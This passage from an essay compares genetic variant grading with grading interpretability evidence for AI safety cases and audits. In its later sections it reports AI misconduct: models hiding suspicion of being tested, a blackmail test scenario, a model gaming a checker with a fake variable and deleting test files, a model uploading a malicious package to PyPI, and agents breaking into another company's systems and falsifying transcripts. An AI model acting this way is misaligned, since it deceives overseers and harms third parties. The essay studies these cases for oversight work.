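A later study, *Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines* (Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020), had three laboratories grade each of 158 variants. They fully agreed on 54% at first, and 11% had differences that could affect care. The label "likely pathogenic" was particularly unreliable. Another laboratory gave a verdict of uncertain for 63% of the variants that one laboratory had submitted as likely pathogenic, compared with 21% of those submitted as pathogenic.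 These percentages are rough because the two classes together had only 28 variants.

The study's figure of 84% agreement after discussion excludes 18 disputed variants that did not go through the review. Counting them as disagreements lowers the figure to 75%. Initial agreement rose from 34% to 54% between the two studies, but they used different variants, so the rise may not reflect experience with the guideline.

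### When everyone has the same evidence

Laboratories can disagree because they apply the rules differently or because they have found different evidence. In the pilot of version 4 that they presented in March 2026, Biesecker and colleagues mostly removed differences in evidence by giving participants clinical data, estimates of how common each disease is, and information about how variants in the gene cause it. The pilot therefore tested the rules and instructions, but not the search for evidence.

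Participants from 28 institutions graded 30 variants, and each variant received 26 classifications on average. Biesecker and colleagues measured agreement on three scales. Agreement was above 90% for 28 of the 30 variants on the coarsest scale, which had three levels (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign). It was below 80% for four variants on the finest scale, which had seven levels because it divided the uncertain class into three.

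The table shows some of the difficult cases. An in-frame deletion removes part of the protein without changing how the rest of the gene is read.

| Variant | Expected result | Grades given | Participants who disagreed with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-frame deletion | Likely pathogenic (7 points) | 16 likely pathogenic, 10 uncertain | 12% |
| Another in-frame deletion | Likely pathogenic (8 points) | 7 pathogenic, 16 likely pathogenic, 2 uncertain | 24% |
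| Nonsense variant in a stretch of the gene that may not matter | Uncertain (0 points) | 25 uncertain, 4 likely benign or benign | 3% |
| Missense variant with only frequency data | Likely benign (−1 point) | 24 likely benign, 2 uncertain | 42% |
| Missense variant with only a computer prediction | Likely benign (−1 point) | 26 likely benign | 42% |

Large in-frame deletions accounted for three of the four variants with low agreement on the seven-level scale, so Biesecker and colleagues concluded that the draft needs clearer guidance on them. In the last row, all 26 participants reached the same grade by following the rules, but 11 thought the grade was wrong. Clearer guidance would not help there, because the dispute is about how much evidence "likely benign" should require.

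The pilot's results look far better than the 34% from 2016 partly because the two studies measured agreement differently. The pilot reports the share of participants who chose the same grade for each variant, while the 2016 figure is the share of variants on which every laboratory agreed. By the 2016 measure, with five classes, the pilot's participants all agreed on 12 of 30 variants, or 40%. Full agreement was also harder to reach in the pilot, because at least 23 people had to agree on each variant, whereas in 2016 it was usually three laboratories.

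ClinGen's log of the open pilot that followed in July lists changes to the software but no results on agreement.

### Conflicts on public display

ClinVar publishes each laboratory's classification of a variant along with an overall label, which is "conflicting" if, for example, one laboratory calls the variant pathogenic and another calls it uncertain. It also rates the level of review from zero to four stars. Classifications get one star if they come from a single laboratory that has stated its criteria, or if they conflict. They get two stars if several laboratories agree, three if an expert panel has reviewed them, and four if they come from a professional practice guideline.

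Four laboratories used these public records to find and resolve their disagreements, as Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues (2016) describe in *Clinical Laboratories Implement the ACMG/AMP Guidelines to Resolve Differences*. The laboratories agreed on 88% of the 6,169 variants that at least two of them had classified. For another 8%, one laboratory chose uncertain and another chose benign or likely benign. The remaining 4% were the serious conflicts, where only one side considered the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

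The laboratories re-examined 232 of the conflicts, sharing their reasoning and unpublished evidence. Harrison and colleagues report that they resolved 78% of the serious conflicts and 92% of the others, which raised overall agreement to 92%. The laboratories had not yet re-examined another 492 conflicts. Caleshu and Ashley report that nearly a quarter of the disagreements came from outdated classifications, and that sharing unpublished data could resolve 15%. A conflict in ClinVar may therefore mean only that one laboratory has not updated its entry.

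### How often a grade changes

*Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* (Harrison and Rehm, 2019) followed 571,850 classifications that laboratories had submitted to ClinVar since January 2016. By July 2019, the laboratories had changed only 4,501 of them, or 0.79%. About 92% of the changes were toward greater certainty, such as from likely benign to benign, and 19 were between the benign and pathogenic sides of the scale.

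| Original class | Classifications | Share changed | Moved toward pathogenic | Moved toward benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 63,658 | 0.17% | – | 110 |
| Likely pathogenic | 36,808 | 2.16% | 625 | 171 |
| Uncertain | 272,581 | 0.95% | 657 | 1,927 |
| Likely benign | 140,779 | 0.71% | 70 | 926 |
| Benign | 58,024 | 0.03% | 15 | – |

About three-quarters of the uncertain variants that changed class became benign or likely benign. This supports the usual advice that doctors should not act on an uncertain result as if it were a diagnosis.

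Harrison and Rehm also used the changes to check whether "likely pathogenic" variants have at least a 90% chance of being pathogenic. Of those that moved to another class, 625 became pathogenic and 6 became benign or likely benign, which suggests a 99% chance. But another 165 became uncertain. If these eventually divide in the same proportions as other uncertain variants, the chance is 84%, which Harrison and Rehm consider a worst case.

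Neither figure is a proper calibration, because almost 98% of the likely pathogenic variants had not changed class, and the ones that had may be unusual. An upgrade to "pathogenic" is also a judgment by the same laboratory, which could repeat its original mistake.

The low overall rate of change is weak evidence that the grades are right, because most laboratories re-examine a variant only when they see it in another patient, when a doctor asks or when new guidelines appear. Harrison and Rehm cite studies of particular diseases in which 6.4% to 15% of classifications changed, with significantly higher rates for variants first classified before 2016. They think new evidence, including large population databases, explains part of this difference, and note that it coincided with the adoption of the 2015 guideline.

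Grades can also change when the grading rules change. Wang and colleagues, who compared expert panels' frequency cut-offs, removed the credit for rarity from 1,813 likely pathogenic variants, and 41% of them fell into the uncertain class. The version 4 draft drops that credit but also changes other weights, so the real effect may be different. Many uncertain variants are also close to a boundary; of 2,094 that the panels had graded using population data, 28% were within one point of another class.

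### Twenty genes that experts disputed

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a grade is right. *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* (Hosseini, Kim and colleagues, 2018) re-examined 21 genes that researchers had linked to Brugada syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder that SCN5A variants can cause. Laboratories were routinely testing patients for variants in all 21.

Three teams used ClinGen's scheme for genes to score the published evidence on 21 genes, without seeing each other's work. This took them about 320 hours. They agreed on every gene, rating the evidence as definitive for SCN5A and limited for the other 20. Nine specialists then reviewed the results and voted unanimously to change those 20 ratings to "disputed". The specialists had discussed the genes before voting, so their votes were not independent.

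The specialists accepted that the teams had applied the scoring rules correctly, but they objected to the studies behind the scores. For 19 of the 20 genes, the original researchers had started from a gene that seemed biologically plausible and then looked for rare variants in patients. For 13 of those 19, they had found variants only in isolated patients, with no evidence from relatives and no sign that rare variants were more common in patients than in healthy people. The laboratory experiments suggested ways the variants might cause the disease, but nobody had shown that the assays could distinguish harmful variants from harmless ones.

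Population data later made many of the claims implausible. Hosseini and colleagues cite a study of 12 of the genes in which about 1 person in 23 carried a variant reported to cause Brugada syndrome, although the syndrome affects only about 1 person in 2,000. Another study found rare SCN5A variants in 20.4% of patients and 2.4% of healthy people, but no significant excess of rare variants among patients in any of the 18 disputed genes it examined.

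The evidence for SCN5A also began with a study of a plausible gene in a few small families, and later research confirmed the link. A weak first study therefore doesn't prove that a gene is irrelevant, but 20 of these 21 genes were never confirmed. Interpretability researchers who choose a plausible feature and test it with an uncalibrated intervention could easily produce a similar list of unconfirmed claims.

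### How interpretability researchers describe their evidence

Interpretability has no comparable study in which several teams grade the same claim about a component. The nearest equivalents are two surveys of how papers present their claims.

Lin and Liu found no section on causal assumptions in any paper they examined. They began with ten prominent papers, all read by one person. Six partly discussed their assumptions, and four did not state them. Five of the ten treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needs, and three did so with caveats. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

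For a larger survey, two people independently answered four questions about 30 papers. Lin and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the two coders agreed and $P_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The scale reads like that of Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | Papers on which the coders agreed | Kappa |
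|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could count against the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

The last two questions have the same raw agreement but different kappas, because the coders gave one answer so often on the last question that they would have agreed on about 60% of papers by chance. On the question about assumptions, they often disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers need clearer statements, but the question may also need a clearer definition.

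The coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its title and venue. Lin and Liu emphasize that neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but the coders could hardly have found one from that material. The evidence that the papers lack such a section comes mainly from the ten whose main text someone checked. The number of papers that substitute a validation score is either 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu settle the coders' disagreements.

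### Claims that outrun their methods

Joshi and colleagues placed the wording and methods of 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's causal ladder. Of the 185 claims with an empirical method to compare, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could imply a higher level of evidence than the method provides. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. In a typical one-level gap, a paper describes an activation patching result as "the circuit", which may suggest that no other circuit does the task.

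The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gap. In a more lenient count, Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording, such as "the circuit", which lowered the rate to 47%.

The coders in this study were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims with human oversight, and seven models, including another run of Opus 4.5, then classified them again using the same instructions. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction.

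The models agreed fairly well on the level of each method (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66). On the level of the wording, their alpha was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance, and all seven agreed on only 34% of claims. The share of claims in which a model found a gap ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large). Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session.

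Some of this disagreement may come from the definitions. The coders' instructions put "encodes" on the highest level, so a probe result described with that word has a two-level gap. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a lowest-level claim, so the same description would have no gap under that definition.

Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models have probably learned from many of the same interpretability papers and could share the same misreadings. Joshi and colleagues call agreement between models a consistency check for that reason. They also warn against using the gap rate to judge whether findings are true. For example, several groups had independently replicated the results of one paper whose wording was too strong.

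### What brought geneticists closer together

In genetics, discussion has the clearest record of raising agreement between graders. It did so in all three projects in which laboratories compared their reasons, and it also showed which criteria needed clearer wording. But some of the increase may have come from graders deferring to colleagues, so a better test of the revised criteria is whether new graders agree before discussing their grades.

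Training also seems to help. *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* describes a program in China that sent five real cases to 53 laboratories. Of 49 participants, 42 found every variant related to the patients' symptoms, but many laboratories misused the guideline's criteria when they graded the variants. The organizers trained the laboratories on those mistakes and sent out five new cases. The laboratories then applied the criteria better and reached more consistent results. There was no untrained group for comparison, so easier cases or practice could explain part of the improvement.

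Expert panels make some of the difficult decisions once so that each laboratory doesn't have to. An early panel adapted the 2015 guideline for the heart muscle gene MYH7, mostly by removing criteria that did not apply and making others more specific. Caleshu and Ashley report high agreement in initial tests of the new rules. Experts can also notice that a whole group of studies has the same weakness even when every grader has followed the scoring rules, as the Brugada review shows.

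Interpretability researchers could start by writing worked examples that show, for instance, what counts as a matched control or as partial disclosure of an assumption. They could then ask several teams to grade the same two sets of claims, one supplied with experimental results and one for which the teams must find the evidence themselves. If the teams agreed much better on the first set, the search for evidence would need more attention than the wording of the criteria.

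## How graded claims would serve safety cases and audits

To use a claim about a component to justify releasing a model, a developer has to fit that claim into a larger argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot help a novice write a computer virus". Evidence is a test result or other record of fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones.

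Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including mechanistic evidence, ordinary tests, expert judgment, formal methods and data from systems in use. The families can overlap, so an ablation could count as both mechanistic evidence and a test. The taxonomy identifies what kind of evidence an ablation is, but an auditor also needs to know how much to trust it, and a grade would add that information.

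### Where a component enters the argument

Suppose a developer wants to let a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself, work on a company's servers. One part of an invented safety case might go like this:

1. The agent is acceptably safe to use on these servers.
2. One reason is that a detector will alert staff in time if the agent tries to switch off its monitoring.
3. The detector works because a certain direction in the model's activations is active whenever the agent is about to try.
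4. In 100 staged attempts, the direction was active 97 times.

A grade for the component would apply only to the third statement. Even a top grade would not show that real attempts resemble staged ones, or that staff would respond in time.

The right claim to grade depends on what the developer plans to do with the component. If the developer plans to use the direction to detect attempts, the claim need only be that the two are reliably associated. If the developer plans to suppress the direction so that the agent never tries, the claim is causal and needs evidence from interventions. If the developer wants to drop the monitoring because the direction is gone, the safety case must show that nothing else in the model can produce the behavior, which is a much stronger claim.

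Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that safety cases for advanced AI sometimes leave out the argument linking evidence to claims. One published example cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. A safety case could easily make the same mistake with a model component by citing a successful ablation as evidence that the model is safe, with no argument connecting the two.

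They also object that most of these safety cases cover only the decision to release a model. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe because of choices they made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. A similar argument for a component might include how training produced it, but that can be hard to find out. When Anthropic studied how the later stages of training had changed the behavior of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during those stages. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained more than looking at the features.

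### How Anthropic uses interpretability now

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to look for problems that the model's answers didn't reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool helped diagnose unwanted behavior and revealed signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. They checked these findings with other methods.

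Such suspicions matter because a model might behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. In one simulation, Claude can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In some runs where it didn't, text generated from its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing of the kind. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never voiced any.

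Anthropic also publishes a system card, a report on its tests, with each major model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. In 7.6% of the model's turns, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test, and in another 9.4% the signs were unclear. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions and found such signs in only seven. A probe for the same suspicion agreed only weakly with the signs found in the text.

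To test whether the suspicion affects behavior, Anthropic inhibited three directions related to it in an early version of the model. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Inhibiting directions for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, had modest effects or no statistically clear effect.

Anthropic had no such experiment for other claims in the card. In one training task, the model used macros despite an instruction not to, then added an unused variable named No_macro_used and set it to "True". The text produced from its activations described this as a trick to mislead an automatic checker. Anthropic says it did not test whether these thoughts about a checker influenced what the model wrote.

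The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports test awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such a score sounds like evidence of a cause, but cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

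Investigations of real incidents use interpretability too. In one incident, a configuration error left a hacking exercise connected to the internet, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Its written reasoning repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic concluded that tools for reading activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state supported. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions because researchers have the most experience interpreting those, not because they had been measured to be more accurate. The written reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

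*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to work that could help with safety sooner. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey thinks better tools are urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for other monitors to read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute is also cautious, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

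It is hard to tell how much any of this affects a decision to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's judgments about its risk categories are ultimately based on "vibes", though usually good ones. He also asks what result in a test of biological risk would have crossed the company's threshold. Developers could set such thresholds for graded claims in advance, for example by deciding what grade a detector needs before anyone may rely on it.

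### Claims that nothing causes a behavior

The most reassuring claim a developer could make is that no component of a model produces a dangerous behavior. A scheme based on variant classification can't grade that claim, because it applies to one component at a time. A good experiment can show that a particular component causes a behavior, but it can't rule out causes in parts of the model that nobody has examined. Clinical genetics has the same limit, since a laboratory can call a variant benign without implying that the rest of the person's genome is harmless.

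Adding up grades for individual components doesn't show that the whole model is harmless. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and each is 99.9% certain to be harmless. If those judgments are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are harmless is only about 37%. Components can also stand in for one another, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do, so researchers would have to test combinations. That model has 144 attention heads but 10,296 pairs of heads, and far more groups of three or four.

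A behavior can also disappear from tests while its cause remains. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and developers judge them partly by whether the model stops answering questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A safety case that cited the lower test scores as proof that the knowledge was gone would have been wrong about those models.

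A developer can make more progress by grading the search instead of the components, which means measuring how often the search finds a cause when there is one. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor that could translate activations into text identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of its attempts without access to the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

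That is a real improvement for an auditor looking for clues, but a failed search would still say almost nothing about absence. If $d$ is the share of hidden motivations that the search finds and $f$ is the share of harmless models in which it raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden motivation by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

With $d$ at 0.15 and no false alarms, the factor is 0.85, so a 10% chance that the model has a hidden motivation would fall only to about 8.6%. The search would have to find about 95% of hidden motivations for a clean result to count as strong evidence on the genetic scale, and about 52% for it to count as supporting evidence.

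Repeating the search could help, since 20 attempts would find the motivation about 96% of the time if they were independent. But all 20 will miss a motivation that the tool can't detect, so a developer would have to measure the success rate of the whole series on many kinds of planted motivation. That rate would apply to natural motivations only if they are as easy to find as planted ones.

Interpretability can be useful despite these limits because behavioral tests also have trouble showing that a behavior is absent. A deceptive model that recognizes a test can give the right answers, but it presumably has less control over its internal computations than over what it writes. Reading its activations is therefore worthwhile even if the reading is often wrong, provided it doesn't miss the same things as the behavioral tests.

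This argument supports interpretability as one of several safeguards, but an interpretability analysis that finds nothing harmful doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Interpretability is more persuasive when it finds something, because other methods can then test the finding. To argue that a model is safe, a developer would do better to make a narrower claim, such as an upper limit on how often a behavior occurs with prompts sampled in a stated way, or to test directly whether the model is capable of the harm.

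### A draft entry

A safety case that cites a claim about a component could refer to a short entry that records the evidence for it. The table shows a possible entry for Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence comes from the system card, but the grade is only an illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inhibiting directions related to test awareness makes the model cooperate more with misuse |
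| Model version | An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, not the released one |
| Scope | Automated audits with simulated users, at one steering strength |
| Evidence from interventions | Cooperation with misuse increased; unrelated directions had modest or unclear effects |
| Evidence from reading activations | The directions come from matched prompts that differ in whether they describe test awareness, monitoring or a change of behavior when observed |
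| Recurrence | Anthropic reports broadly similar effects in earlier models |
| Evidence against | A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with another tool; no control direction for general caution; no calibration on known causes |
| Grade | Probable for this claim; uncertain for the claim that suspecting a test is what restrains the model |
| Grader | A named person or group outside the team that ran the experiment |
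| Review date | Before the release of the final version, and again after any further training |

The two grades differ because the intervention supports the narrow claim better than it supports the explanation. Inhibiting the directions changed the model's behavior, but the directions might also carry something like general caution, and using directions about trains as a control doesn't rule that out. A direction for caution in situations unrelated to tests would be a better-matched control.

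The entry needs a field for evidence against the claim because researchers may otherwise mention a second method only when it agrees with the first. In another training task, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. The text from its activations mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but a sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the text and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. This explanation may well be right, but the disagreement belongs in the entry so that an auditor can judge it.

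Entries would be most useful in one searchable place. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where oversight bodies could compare safety cases and trace changes to them. If the registry also recorded which entries each safety case relied on, a regulator could find every affected case when a grade changed. Lee and colleagues also warn that a company using another developer's model may not know when the model has changed. An entry should therefore expire when the model version changes, unless someone repeats enough of the tests to show the result still holds.

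### What each grade could permit

In genetics, each class comes with a rough expectation about what a doctor will do. A grade for a component would need a similar expectation about what a developer will do, or two developers could treat the same grade very differently. The next table applies four possible grades to the detector on the coding agent.

| Grade | Use in a safety case | The detector |
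|---|---|---|
| Established | May support a step of the argument within the stated scope | Staff may rely on it for this model version and the kinds of attempt in the tests |
| Probable | May support a safeguard if a different safeguard would limit the harm from its failure | It runs alongside a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning |
| Uncertain | May justify more tests or more caution, but not fewer safeguards | Its alerts go to a reviewer, and the safety case must succeed without it |
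| Refuted | Leaves the argument, along with every conclusion that needed it | The developer reconsiders the release |

Anthropic runs activation monitors but does not make them its main defense, which resembles the rows for "probable" and "uncertain". Few claims about components of a large language model could be graded "established" today, because so few tests have a measured error rate. A claim about the measured effect of one intervention on one version of a model would be the most likely to qualify.

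The uncertain grade will probably be the most common, as it is for genetic variants in ClinVar, and the one people are most tempted to misuse. A developer may treat an uncertain claim as partial proof, and a critic may treat it as a sign of danger. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by assuming the claim is false and checking whether the safety case still holds. If it does, the release doesn't have to wait for a better grade. If it doesn't, the auditor should ask for the experiment most likely to change the grade. Until the result arrives, the developer should keep the safeguards that would make the claim unnecessary.

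An auditor can treat an uncertain grade much as doctors treat a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), as a reason for closer monitoring but not for a major decision. An uncertain sign that a model is hiding something can justify a few days of more testing, but removing a monitor should require stronger evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

The PyPI incident shows how to follow up an uncertain finding. The activation readings did not settle what Claude Mythos 5 believed about its environment, so Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to uploading the package, clearer signs of a real environment raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned its original upload route in every run only when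 a message stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet.

This experiment shows that a developer could not rely on the model to stop just because it had noticed that its target might be real. For a safety case, that is more useful to know than what the model believed, which the experiment doesn't settle.

### False confidence and self-grading

Safety engineers call a safety case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". A grading scheme could make this worse, because a page of completed fields looks rigorous even if the experiments are poor. Feakins and colleagues cite a related criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that problems arise when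 someone writes the document at the end.

Much the same reply works for graded entries. If researchers record the claim and the threshold in an entry before the experiment, it is harder for them to choose a flattering claim later. Regulators could also have another team redo the experiments for a random sample of entries. If the sampled grades were often too high, everyone would know how much to discount the rest. Without such checks, the objection seems strong to me, because nobody can tell a good control from a bad one by the form alone.

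A developer also has an interest in the result. Anthropic at first described the PyPI incident and two others as closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. It later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, and now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

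Haste may explain the first verdict better than self-interest does, since Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and published the correction itself. But an outside grader would have had less reason to prefer the milder reading. Genetic laboratories also grade their own findings, but other laboratories can keep them in check by examining the same variants and publishing conflicting grades. Nobody outside a company can do that with a closed model unless the company gives them access.

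### Access for outsiders

Investigators' access can be very limited even after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's.

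No grading scheme could have helped those investigators examine a model that was no longer available, but a rule about storage might have. If a safety case relies on a graded claim about a model, the rule could require the developer to keep that version of the model, and the tools that produced the evidence, for as long as the case is in force.

Anthropic's agreement with METR after its own incidents is more generous. It gives METR eight weeks, which can be extended, and transcripts from outside the incident period, and it lets employees share confidential information. An auditor with these terms could rerun a sample of the experiments behind a grade if the agreement also gave access to the model's activations.

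An outside auditor could test a developer's interpretability methods without seeing the model's weights. The auditor would write training data for a hidden behavior and give it to a separate team at the company, which would train the behavior into some copies of the model and leave other copies alone. The interpretability team would then examine all the copies without knowing which were which. The auditor would learn how often the team finds a planted behavior and how often it raises a false alarm. The company would have to prevent the first team from telling the second which copies it had changed, and the auditor would have to trust or verify that it had done so.

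### Rules that harden too early

A scheme that regulators adopt now might reward methods that researchers are about to abandon. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team made a similar change within about a year. A scheme written in 2023 could have required a circuit diagram for every claim, which neither team would now consider the best use of its time. Feakins and colleagues raise this worry about safety cases in general. They criticize a proposal to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to let developers argue from the details of a particular system.

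The 2015 genetic rules were also published before anyone had calibrated them, and they were useful partly because they gave later researchers something definite to test. But a laboratory can reclassify a variant years later, while a bad rule about AI could affect the release of several generations of models before anyone corrects it. A first scheme for components should therefore fix the fields of an entry, which are unlikely to change much, and leave the choice of method open. Each grade should also include the version of the rules used to assign it, so that nobody compares grades from different versions by mistake.

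Developers already publish some commitments in a form that allows for change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former safety goals, including one from February 2026 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks by January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026 and kept the original wording. The company judged its own success, but outsiders can at least compare the result with what it had promised.

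Researchers also grade their own work informally. In *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), the Anthropic team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. A formal scheme could begin with that distinction by requiring the researchers behind each claim in a safety case to state whether they think others should rely on it yet.
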